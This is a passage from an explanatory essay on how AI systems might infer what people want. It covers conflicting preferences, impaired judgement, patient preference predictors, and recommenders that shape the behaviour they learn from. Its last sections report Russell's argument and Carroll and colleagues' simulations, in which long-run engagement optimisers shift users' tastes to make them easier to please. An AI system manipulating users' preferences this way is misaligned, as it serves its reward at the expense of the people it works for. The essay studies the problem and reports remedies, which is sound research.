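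In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposes giving weight to preferences at every level instead of letting one level override the rest. He starts from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make when they imagine two situations and judge one to be better. These can contradict one another. The machine would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, let meta-preferences (preferences about preferences) raise or lower the weights of others, and combine them all into a single utility function.

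Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app gets 4 points from Maya's wish for an hour to herself and 3 from her craving for the next clip, while sleep gets 5 from her wish to feel rested. The app wins, 7 to 5. If her wish not to be ruled by cravings cuts the weight of the craving to a fifth, the app gets 4.6 and sleep wins. If it only halves that weight, the app gets 5.5 and still wins. Armstrong's method uses information that the other rules discard, and neither her impulses nor her ideals win automatically. But someone has to decide how much a meta-preference can reduce the weight of the preferences it opposes, and in this example that choice determines whether the app or sleep wins.

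### Whether there is a consistent Maya to recover

The idea of true, informed or corrected preferences may rest on a mistaken picture of people. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who try to correct people's preferences implicitly imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell causes the errors, and the economist must work out what the person inside wants. They object that no psychological theory describes such an inner person or explains how she would form her preferences.

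Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The difference in framing seems a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

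Familiar choices can shift as well. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The study shows that hunger affected their choices, but it doesn't show which snack they really wanted.

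The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when someone asks for them comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In 1971 they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | +$3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | +$3.94 |

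When choosing between two bets, many people took the safer one, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often named a higher price for the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the size of the prize when they name a price. People with a fixed ranking of the bets should have ranked them the same way in both tasks.

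This is a serious problem for a machine that tries to settle Maya's case by asking her. She might rank her options one way when asked "Which would you rather do tonight?" and the opposite way when asked "How much would someone have to pay you to give up each one?" Questions about happiness cannot reliably resolve the conflict either. Infante and colleagues point out that people's ratings of their own lives depend on what they are thinking about at the time, so a survey that mentions sleep may make sleep seem more important.

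They acknowledge that their critique has limits. Some energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. But there is no similarly objective way to rank watching videos against sleeping.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends correcting preferences, denies that this requires an inner person. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper in the dispute, describes his example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets each one. He thinks she would clearly prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Infante and colleagues replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ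 above* proposes instead that a person's corrected preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent, even if no part of her mind has already produced them.

This answers the psychological objection, but people can usually become consistent in more than one way. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options, so standard theory implies that one of these preferences should change. As Infante and colleagues observe, the theory does not determine which. Maya could likewise become consistent by always sleeping or by always watching. Hausman's example is persuasive because nearly all the woman's attitudes support the same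 conclusion, but the method is much less helpful for someone who is evenly divided.

### Replacing preferences as the target

If people construct their preferences, a machine could try to learn what they construct them from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes decisions in three stages. People evaluate their options by separate standards, such as health or fun. They weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then they act. A record of choices contains only the last stage. The record of Maya's ten nights can't show whether she opened the app for fun, for company or to avoid thinking about work, although her reason matters for predicting what she would want if the app disappeared.

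The second stage may also remain incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, adding $50 to one would settle the choice, but here it probably wouldn't. An ordinary utility function can't represent this kind of incompleteness, because it gives every option a number, so two options must either tie or have one rank above the other.

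The paper therefore proposes that machines should follow standards suited to their role. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. It shouldn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it should help her understand the options without claiming that one is best. It should give her lasting values more weight than a momentary request when the two conflict, and it should refuse to help her harm other people. The paper argues that much existing training already works this way. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge how helpful or truthful an answer is, rather than say what they want for themselves.

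The proposal does not require finding one true ranking of Maya's preferences, but the machine must still deal with the conflict when it acts. If she asks for another video at midnight, a good assistant has to decide whether this is a momentary request that goes against her values or a decision it should respect. The paper leaves the exact standards for society to negotiate. A video feed's role is also less clear than an assistant's. A company might describe its feed as an entertainer, and by that standard it would not need to tell Maya to go to bed.

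### Where the rules agree

Suppose that at noon Maya sets a limit that closes the app at eleven. Most of these views give some reason to let her. She chooses with a clear head, away from the cues that might make a midnight choice suspect, and the limit supports the desire she wants to act on. A good assistant would also respect her choice. Even people who deny that Maya is more truly herself at noon can welcome the limit as one more option for her. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, Harald similarly suggests helping people reflect on what they want from life and letting them choose their own nudges.

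Asking Maya also has wide support, though for different reasons. Asking might reveal a preference she already has, help her form one, or simply show respect for her right to decide. How to ask depends on the reason. To find an existing preference, a machine should ask in several ways and check that the answers match. If she is forming a preference as she answers, the machine should give her time and avoid wording that pushes her towards one option.

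The rules part at 11.40, when Maya asks the app to lift the limit.

| What counts | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| Choices that no other choice contradicts | The rule can't say, unless there is evidence that one of her two decisions was suspect |
| Informed preferences | Lift the limit if she has learned something relevant since noon, such as that her morning meeting is cancelled |
| Meta-preferences | Keep the limit if she still wants her desire for sleep to win |
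| Her options, with no inner chooser to recover | Give the noon decision no special authority as the voice of the real Maya |
| The standards of a good assistant | Weigh her values against her request, under rules that people have agreed on |

A delay would avoid some of this disagreement. If the limit lifts twenty minutes after Maya asks, as it did for some participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, she keeps the final decision but has time to reconsider. Randy, the executive who defends engagement in the dialogue, would still object that it is disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an ideal she supposedly holds. His objection is weaker if Maya chose the delay herself, but it applies fully if the company imposed it after inferring from her record that she would be better off asleep.

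## When judgement is impaired

Randy's objection is strongest when Maya is able to decide for herself at 11.40. Someone who is very drunk, manic or living with advanced dementia may not be able to, so her choices may be poor evidence of what she wants, and another person may have to decide for her. An ordinary lapse of self-control is different, because the person still understands what she is choosing.

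A machine that learns from records needs information on how long an impairment lasts, because that determines what it can compare the impaired choices with.

| Impairment | Examples | What the record offers for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | Drink, fatigue, panic | Her choices the day before and the day after |
| Recurrent | Addiction, mania | Her choices between episodes, and her comments on earlier ones |
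| Lasting | Dementia, brain injury | Only what she did and said before it began |

The categories overlap, since people with dementia often think more clearly at some times of day than at others, and some brain injuries heal. But ignoring the categories leads to obvious mistakes. Suppose a woman buys only small household items for eleven months, then orders three pianos during a week of mania. A shop that bases its recommendations on her total purchases for the year will treat the pianos as part of her usual taste and recommend piano stools.

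### What the law means by capacity

Many countries have a legal test for decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain, which may be temporary, prevents her from doing one of these things. After four glasses of wine, Maya may well have the capacity to choose a video but not to sign a mortgage.

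The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and it forbids anyone to conclude that a person lacks it merely because her decision is unwise. English courts already took a similar view. In a 1994 case, a man with paranoid schizophrenia, who believed he was a great doctor, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, although they thought he would probably die without the operation. The court found that he understood the proposed treatment and had made a clear choice, so it upheld his refusal, and he survived.

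Incapacity is nonetheless common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when key medical decisions are due. Among psychiatric inpatients, an average of around 40% to 45% lack capacity to make decisions about treatment.

The legal test concerns how a person reaches a decision, so behavioural records are badly suited to it because they usually contain only the decision itself. A choice model also tends to interpret a choice that doesn't fit someone's usual pattern as probably an error, which is the inference the law forbids. If Maya gave £5,000 to a donkey sanctuary, a Boltzmann model fitted to her past spending would treat the gift as noise, whereas a court would ask whether she understood what she was doing.

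### Two theories of addiction

Economists disagree about whether someone who takes a drug every day is choosing what she wants. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that she may be. In their model, past use builds up a stock, part of which fades each day:

stock tomorrow = (1 − d) × stock today + use today

If d is 0.5 and she takes one dose a day, the stock is 1 after the first day, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. A larger stock makes her life worse overall, for example by damaging her health, but it also makes the next dose more valuable to her. She foresees both effects and takes the drug only if she expects her whole future to be better with it. On this account, she may be unhappy, but stopping her would make her unhappier.

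The theory predicts that people will cut down now if they expect the drug to cost more next year, because taking it today will make them want it more when it is expensive. Becker, Grossman and Murphy reported this pattern in American cigarette sales in 1994. But Gruber and Kőszegi pointed out in 2001 that smokers with self-control problems would also cut down if they looked ahead. The sales figures are therefore evidence that smokers plan, but they don't show whether smokers want each cigarette they smoke.

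Bernheim and Rangel proposed in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) that drug use is often a mistake. In their model, a person is in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode, she weighs the consequences of her choices, including the risk of future mistakes. Cues, such as the sight of a lighter, can switch her into the hot mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Cues trigger this switch more easily the more she has used the drug. While in the cold mode, she can protect herself by avoiding places where people use the drug or by entering a clinic.

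This explains why some drinkers volunteer to take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. Becker and Murphy's addict would have no use for it, because she never expects to drink against her own wishes. However, a hot mode that allows no choice is too extreme. When clinics give patients vouchers for drug-free urine samples, many stay off drugs for longer, so some people respond to incentives despite their cravings. The vouchers may work partly by persuading people to avoid the cues.

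### Maya's preference reversed

If Becker and Murphy are right about Maya, her seven nights with the app reflect what she wants, given her habit. The earlier estimate, which put the app 0.85 above sleep, can stand. Bernheim and Rangel's model leads to a different answer. Let h be the share of nights on which a cue forces her to open the app, and p the chance that she picks it on any other night:

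share of nights with the app = h + (1 − h)p

Suppose cues force the app on 60% of nights. Since she opens it on 70% of nights overall, she must pick it on 25% of the rest, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Only the unforced nights are evidence of her preference. With β set to 1 as before, they give

U(app) − U(sleep) = ln(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.10

So Maya prefers sleep, and by a wider margin than she preferred the app under the simple model. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of forced nights.

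| Nights on which cues force the app | How often she picks it on other nights | Estimated U(app) − U(sleep) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 60% | 25% | −1.10 |
| 65% | 14% | −1.79 |

Every row fits her record equally well, so we can't tell from her choices which one is right. Even if we knew the figure was 60%, ten nights would be too few, because a rough 95% interval for p would cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A hundred nights in the same proportions would narrow it to between about 3% and 47%, which is enough to conclude that she prefers sleep.

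The app could learn more by experimenting. Suppose it sends notifications on random evenings, and Maya opens the app every evening she gets one but on only a quarter of the others. The notifications would look very much like cues. But a notification might tell her that a friend has posted a new video, which could be a good reason to open the app. As with autoplay, the change in her behaviour would not show whether notifications disrupt her judgement or improve her options.

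### Looking for impairment in the record

A service could instead look for signs of impairment in how people use their devices. *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) compared 3 million nights of sleep, recorded by wearable devices, with the speed of 75 million typing and clicking tasks on a search engine. People's speed varied over the day much as laboratory studies of sleep would predict. After two consecutive nights with less than six hours' sleep, they performed worse for six days.

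These are averages over a huge number of interactions. On any one evening, Maya may type slowly because she is eating. Later work has tried to detect impairment in individuals. In a 2020 laboratory study by Suffoletto and colleagues, 22 adults drank alcohol and then walked with a smartphone. Changes in their walk could be used to tell, with about 90% accuracy, whether they were above the American drink-driving limit. A small 2018 study by Zulueta and colleagues found that the typing patterns of people with bipolar disorder were related to the severity of their symptoms.

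Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if impairment were rare. Suppose Maya is badly impaired on 5% of evenings, and a detector flags 90% of those evenings but also 10% of her ordinary ones. Over 1,000 evenings, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A chatbot that tries to recognise users in crisis has the same problem.

The false alarms would also affect some people more than others. A detector that compared everyone with the average typist would keep flagging people who have a tremor or are writing in a second language. Comparing each person with her own past avoids this, but it could miss a slow decline such as early dementia, because the impaired typing would gradually become her normal pattern.

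Regret is another possible sign. *I regretted the minute I pressed share* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews, diaries and surveys with 569 American Facebook users to explain why people regretted posts. Some had been very emotional, drunk or on drugs when they posted. Others had misjudged their friends' standards, or someone they hadn't expected had read the post. A deleted post is therefore weak evidence of impairment, since a sober person may delete a post after her boss sees it.

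Because these signals are so unreliable, the right response depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. In 2008, Google offered a Gmail feature called Mail Goggles, which made people solve simple sums before they could send email late on a weekend night. A false alarm delayed a sober user by about a minute, and she had turned the feature on herself. If Maya's bank blocked her gift to the donkey sanctuary because she was typing slowly, it would overrule a decision she may have been fully able to make. Even if she were impaired, she could still have the capacity to make that particular decision.

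### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors sometimes have to act when a patient cannot decide and will not recover in time. In the United States, the usual standard is substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. English law requires a decision in her best interests, taking her past wishes into account. The best guide is an advance directive, a document in which she recorded her wishes while she had capacity, but most people never write one.

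The decision then usually falls to relatives. Funer and Hempeler cite a review of studies with hypothetical treatment scenarios in which relatives misjudged the person's preference about a third of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help relatives decide. It would use a large survey of people's treatment preferences to predict what a patient of a given age, sex and background would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want doctors to use such a tool if a car accident left them unable to decide.

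Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what other people her age tend to prefer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a version that learns from the patient's own records. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

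The personalised predictor would be a general language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text that S wrote or that describes her, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records, Facebook likes and purchases. The designers could give medically relevant material more weight by training on it more times. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what S would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. Ideally, she would have agreed to this in advance and been able to exclude some material, such as posts more than a decade old. Nobody had built or tested such a system when Earp and colleagues proposed it.

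According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned from medical records could easily count a patient's distrust of the hospital as a wish for resuscitation.

### How accurate the predictions are

Starke, Jox and colleagues, two of whom had criticised the personalised predictor, have since tested a related system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's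 answers better than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

The comparison with partners is encouraging because it concerns the same people and the same question. The 70.6% is harder to interpret on its own. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, for example, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time. The models also learned from survey answers, which are a much more direct source than emails, likes and purchases would be.

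Supporters of the personalised predictor also cite *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

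Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, reports that the simulations inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time, but in the original study they matched 68.85% of people's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. When participants retook the survey, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get their headline result of 0.85, which is therefore scaled by people's own consistency. In a later version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they used a newer model and also tried other kinds of data.

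| Version and data | Answers matched | People's own consistency | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, interviews | 68.85% | 81.25% | 0.85 |
| Later, demographic data only | 60.4% | 79.5% | 0.76 |
| Later, interviews | 69.4% | 79.5% | 0.87 |
| Later, interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 79.5% | 0.92 |

Scaling is a fair way to compare methods, since no simulation can be expected to predict answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But a family deciding about a feeding tube needs to know how often the prediction is right, which for these survey questions was about seven times in ten. Marchegiani presents the scaled figure as a plain success rate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, make much the same mistake when they describe an accuracy of "about 85%" as approaching people's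 own consistency.

The later version contains a more serious warning for medical use. Participants also played games in which they could win real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Even with the interviews and surveys, none of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than guessing the group's average for everyone. A simulation that can predict what someone says in a survey may therefore fail to predict what she does when something is at stake.

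Nobody can directly check a prediction about a patient who has permanently lost capacity. Earp and colleagues concede this, and point out that it applies equally to relatives' guesses. They suggest asking people with capacity about hypothetical treatments and comparing the answers with what relatives and machines predict. Researchers could also study patients shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover, though a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness.

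### Predicting wishes or finding them

Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor fails however accurate it is. If a patient's records contain clear evidence of what she would want, her family should read it, and the predictor is unnecessary. If they contain none, the model will use patterns it learned from other people and present the result as her wishes, which is unhelpful and possibly misleading.

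Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the opinion she had expressed most often. This is another case of preference falsification, and it could determine whether she lives.

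Marchegiani would use a search tool instead. It would convert the doctor's question and each passage in Alice's records into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and find the passages closest to the question. The family would then see her actual words, with the date and the recipient, sorted into statements for and against treatment. They could give more weight to a long conversation last month than to a joke from years ago. The drawback, as Marchegiani acknowledges, is a loss of privacy. A search for Alice's views on life support might show her parents that she was having an affair, or reveal what her friends had told her in confidence.

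Sorting the statements also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample results, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment. But registered donors give their organs after they die, and may still want doctors to do everything possible to keep them alive. The tool also lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for treatment, although many religious people refuse it.

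The dilemma also overlooks evidence that is relevant but not decisive. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. A search tool would work well for the stated answers. A model might do better at inferring the others, by combining hints that mean little separately. For the remaining half of the questions, the interviews offered no basis for an answer, and Marchegiani's worry applies in full.

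Earp and colleagues' 2026 defence came out a month before Marchegiani's article, but some of its replies to earlier critics are relevant. They argue that a predictor could give reasons for its answer, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. That would help a family a great deal if the email existed, but Marchegiani notes that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message. The system would have to search the archive to check the reason it gave, so in practice it would need both fine-tuning and search.

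Earp and colleagues also accept that people present a polished version of themselves on social media, but reply that patients may do the same when discussing future care with a doctor, and that some people express themselves more honestly online. To address privacy concerns, they propose asking for consent beforehand and running the model on a local computer, so that no outside company receives the data.

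Funer and Hempeler object that even a perfect prediction of what someone wants is not her decision, whereas she makes a decision when she signs an advance directive. They would therefore put at least as much effort into helping people plan ahead as into predicting their wishes. Park and colleagues' results suggest that planning need not take long. When they randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Half an hour of questions about treatment might be more useful than ten years of emails, and the person could correct any misunderstanding herself.

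### Whether earlier wishes bind a person with dementia

Even a clear earlier decision may conflict with what a person seems to want now. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited regularly. She enjoyed mystery novels, although she seemed to open them at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Suppose Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

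Dworkin concluded that doctors should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo still has experiences, but he believed she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. When she still could, she decided she did not want it to end this way. For Dworkin, her right to shape her own life includes the right to make that decision in advance.

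The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). Healthy people often know little about dementia and may imagine it as worse than it would be for them. Normally they can change their minds as they learn more, but Margo can no longer revise her document. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She thought doctors should give priority to the woman in front of them, who is enjoying her life and would lose it.

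Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia breaks the psychological connection between the earlier and later Margo, which would make the document one person's decision about another. This is harder to accept, since it would also seem to mean that Margo's husband was no longer married to her. But Dresser's other arguments don't depend on it. In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's view of what dementia takes away, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they have lost the ability to plan. For example, someone who can't organise her own day may sincerely believe that it matters to take part in medical research, and this belief is more than a passing pleasure.

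Earp and colleagues designed their predictor to estimate what a patient wanted when she was last able to decide for herself. If it learned only from what Margo wrote before her illness, it would favour Dworkin's side. They also say carers should ask about a patient's present wishes, which may deserve consideration in their own right. The designers could add recordings of Margo's conversations from this year to the training data, but they would then have to choose how much weight to give the recordings relative to the letters she wrote at forty.

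## When the system shapes the behaviour it learns from

Dementia changed what Margo wanted, but in Maya's case the app that learns from her may itself change what she wants. The app infers a taste from her record, shows her more clips that fit it, and records her responses as confirmation, which creates a loop.

### Two equally appealing clips

Suppose the app has two kinds of clip for Maya, one on restoring tractors and one on pottery. She would open either kind on half of the evenings when she notices it. The app has no data on her yet and happens to put tractor clips at the top of the screen, where she notices them on 90% of evenings, and pottery clips further down, where she notices them on 20%. Over ten evenings, she opens tractor clips 4.5 times and pottery clips once, on average. The app infers that she prefers tractors and stops showing her pottery clips. The table gives the average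 record after 100 evenings.

| | Tractors | Pottery |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings on which the app showed it | 100 | 10 |
| Evenings on which she noticed it | 90 | 2 |
| Evenings on which she opened it | 45 | 1 |
| Share opened when noticed | 50% | 50% |

If the app had put pottery at the top on the first evening, the two columns would be swapped. An app that corrected for position would find the tie shown in the last row, but its estimate for pottery would rest on only two evenings and would not improve unless the app showed pottery to her again.

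The same thing can happen even if Maya notices everything. Suppose the app shows her each kind once. There is a 50% chance that she opens one and skips the other. If she does, an app that always shows the kind with the higher success rate will never show her the other kind again.

Maya's taste stays the same in this example, and only her exposure changes. In practice her taste might change too, or she might click differently because she knows the app is learning from her. All three effects can leave the same record, but an experiment could distinguish them.

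| Effect | In Maya's case | What an experiment would show |
|---|---|---|
| Changed exposure | She opens tractor clips because the app offers little else | If the app shows both kinds equally, she opens both equally |
| Changed preference | After months of tractors, she knows more about engines and enjoys the clips more | If the app shows both kinds equally, she now picks tractors, although she didn't at the start |
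| Strategic behaviour | She skips a tractor clip she would enjoy, because she fears a week of tractors | If she knows the app won't learn from tonight, she opens it |

### Users who steer the feed

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave strategically in this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player picked the songs at random, so nothing people did could affect what they heard.

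The researchers varied only what they told people. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general public's tastes. Before the second session, some participants also learned that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, others learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were told neither.

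Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

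One objection is that telling people an algorithm uses likes is almost asking them to click "like". Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used the buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than people given no information, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. The effect of promising recommendations is even better evidence, because the promise doesn't suggest any particular behaviour.

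One result fits the theory less well. If people were using what they knew about the algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people already believed likes matter most, and so clicked "like" more often regardless of what they had been told.

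In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described how they steer algorithms in their everyday lives. This figure is rough, because the question gave examples of steering and the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones, or used a private browser window for anything they didn't want the algorithm to learn from.

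Steering also makes it harder for a company to compare two versions of its feed. If users click "like" more often after a change, they may prefer the new version, or they may be working harder to correct it.

### Why a predictable user is worth more

Russell goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, arguing that feeds change people's preferences because doing so increases clicks. He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks over the long term will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". It can do this without understanding people, by finding through trial and error that certain sequences of content lead to more clicks later.

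Suppose Maya is in the mood for tractors on half of her evenings and for pottery on the other half, and the app can offer only one. Whichever it offers, she clicks half the time. Now suppose five evenings of clips about engines would make her want tractors on 90% of evenings. She finds the engine clips dull and opens them only 30% of the time.

| Evenings that count towards the app's reward | Expected clicks if it leaves her taste alone | Expected clicks if it changes her taste |
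|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 15 | 24 |

Showing her the engine clips doesn't help an app that counts only the next click, but it helps a lot if the app counts a month of clicks.

The example holds only if what the app shows can change Maya's taste, and if her new taste brings in more extra clicks than the app loses on the dull evenings. The app's reward must also include later clicks, and its training must track people for long enough to detect the connection. If Maya would tire of tractors after a week and delete the app, changing her taste would not increase the app's total clicks.

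The algorithm that X published does not meet these conditions, because it scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get and does no planning beyond them. But if a company tests several such algorithms for months and keeps the one that people use most, it may unintentionally select one that changes their tastes in a profitable direction.

Russell supports the claim with a 2019 magazine article he wrote with two colleagues, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. The argument shows what such a system has an incentive to do, but not that any real feed has done it.

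### Simulated users whose tastes shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the mechanism on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and content suited a user better the closer it was to that direction. The users chose by the Boltzmann rule, but β depended on their taste, so users with certain tastes chose more consistently and were easier to satisfy. Users also tended to drift towards tastes they expected the feed to serve well.

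The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run. They then scored the content users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which was a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
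|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with credit for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving most users towards the same small range of tastes. The content users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The next-step recommender moved users in the same direction but less strongly, so a system can shift people's tastes even when it optimises only for the next step.

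As expected, the third recommender did well on the scores it was trained to maximise. The fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is the more useful result. The researchers also tried estimating users' tastes from their choices, as a real company would have to. Even with these imperfect estimates, the recommender with the extra credit ranked above the one without it. However, the method requires a choice model, so it still has the problem of separating wants from mistakes.

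The researchers designed the simulation to make changing tastes advantageous. It therefore shows that Russell's mechanism can work when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold for real people.

### Whether earlier or later wants should count

The long-run recommender was the best of the three by users' tastes at the time and the worst by the tastes they started with. Deciding whether it served them well means choosing between these standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's reward function depends on her current state of mind, which the machine's actions can change.

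A two-week example shows how the answers differ. Each week, the app shows Maya either a varied feed or celebrity gossip. At first, a week of the varied feed is worth 2 to her and a week of gossip is worth −1. A week of gossip changes her preferences, and from then on gossip is worth 6 a week to her and the varied feed is worth 0. The comparison is between two weeks of the varied feed and two weeks of gossip.

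| Whose wants count | Two varied weeks | Two weeks of gossip | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she started with | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Varied |
| Those she has at the time | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 + 6 = 5 | Gossip |
| Those she ends up with | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Gossip |
| Both sets, each with a veto over any change from the varied feed | Allowed | Her starting wants veto it | Varied |

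Showing one week of each is never the best plan by any of these standards.

Counting the wants Maya has at the time rewards the app for changing her into someone who is easier to please. A recommender that maximises clicks over the long run follows roughly this rule, which may seem the fairest because it judges each week by what she wants during that week. Counting the wants she ends up with rewards the change even more, because she then also approves of the week she disliked at the time. Training a chatbot on people's approval of its finished answers comes close to this rule.

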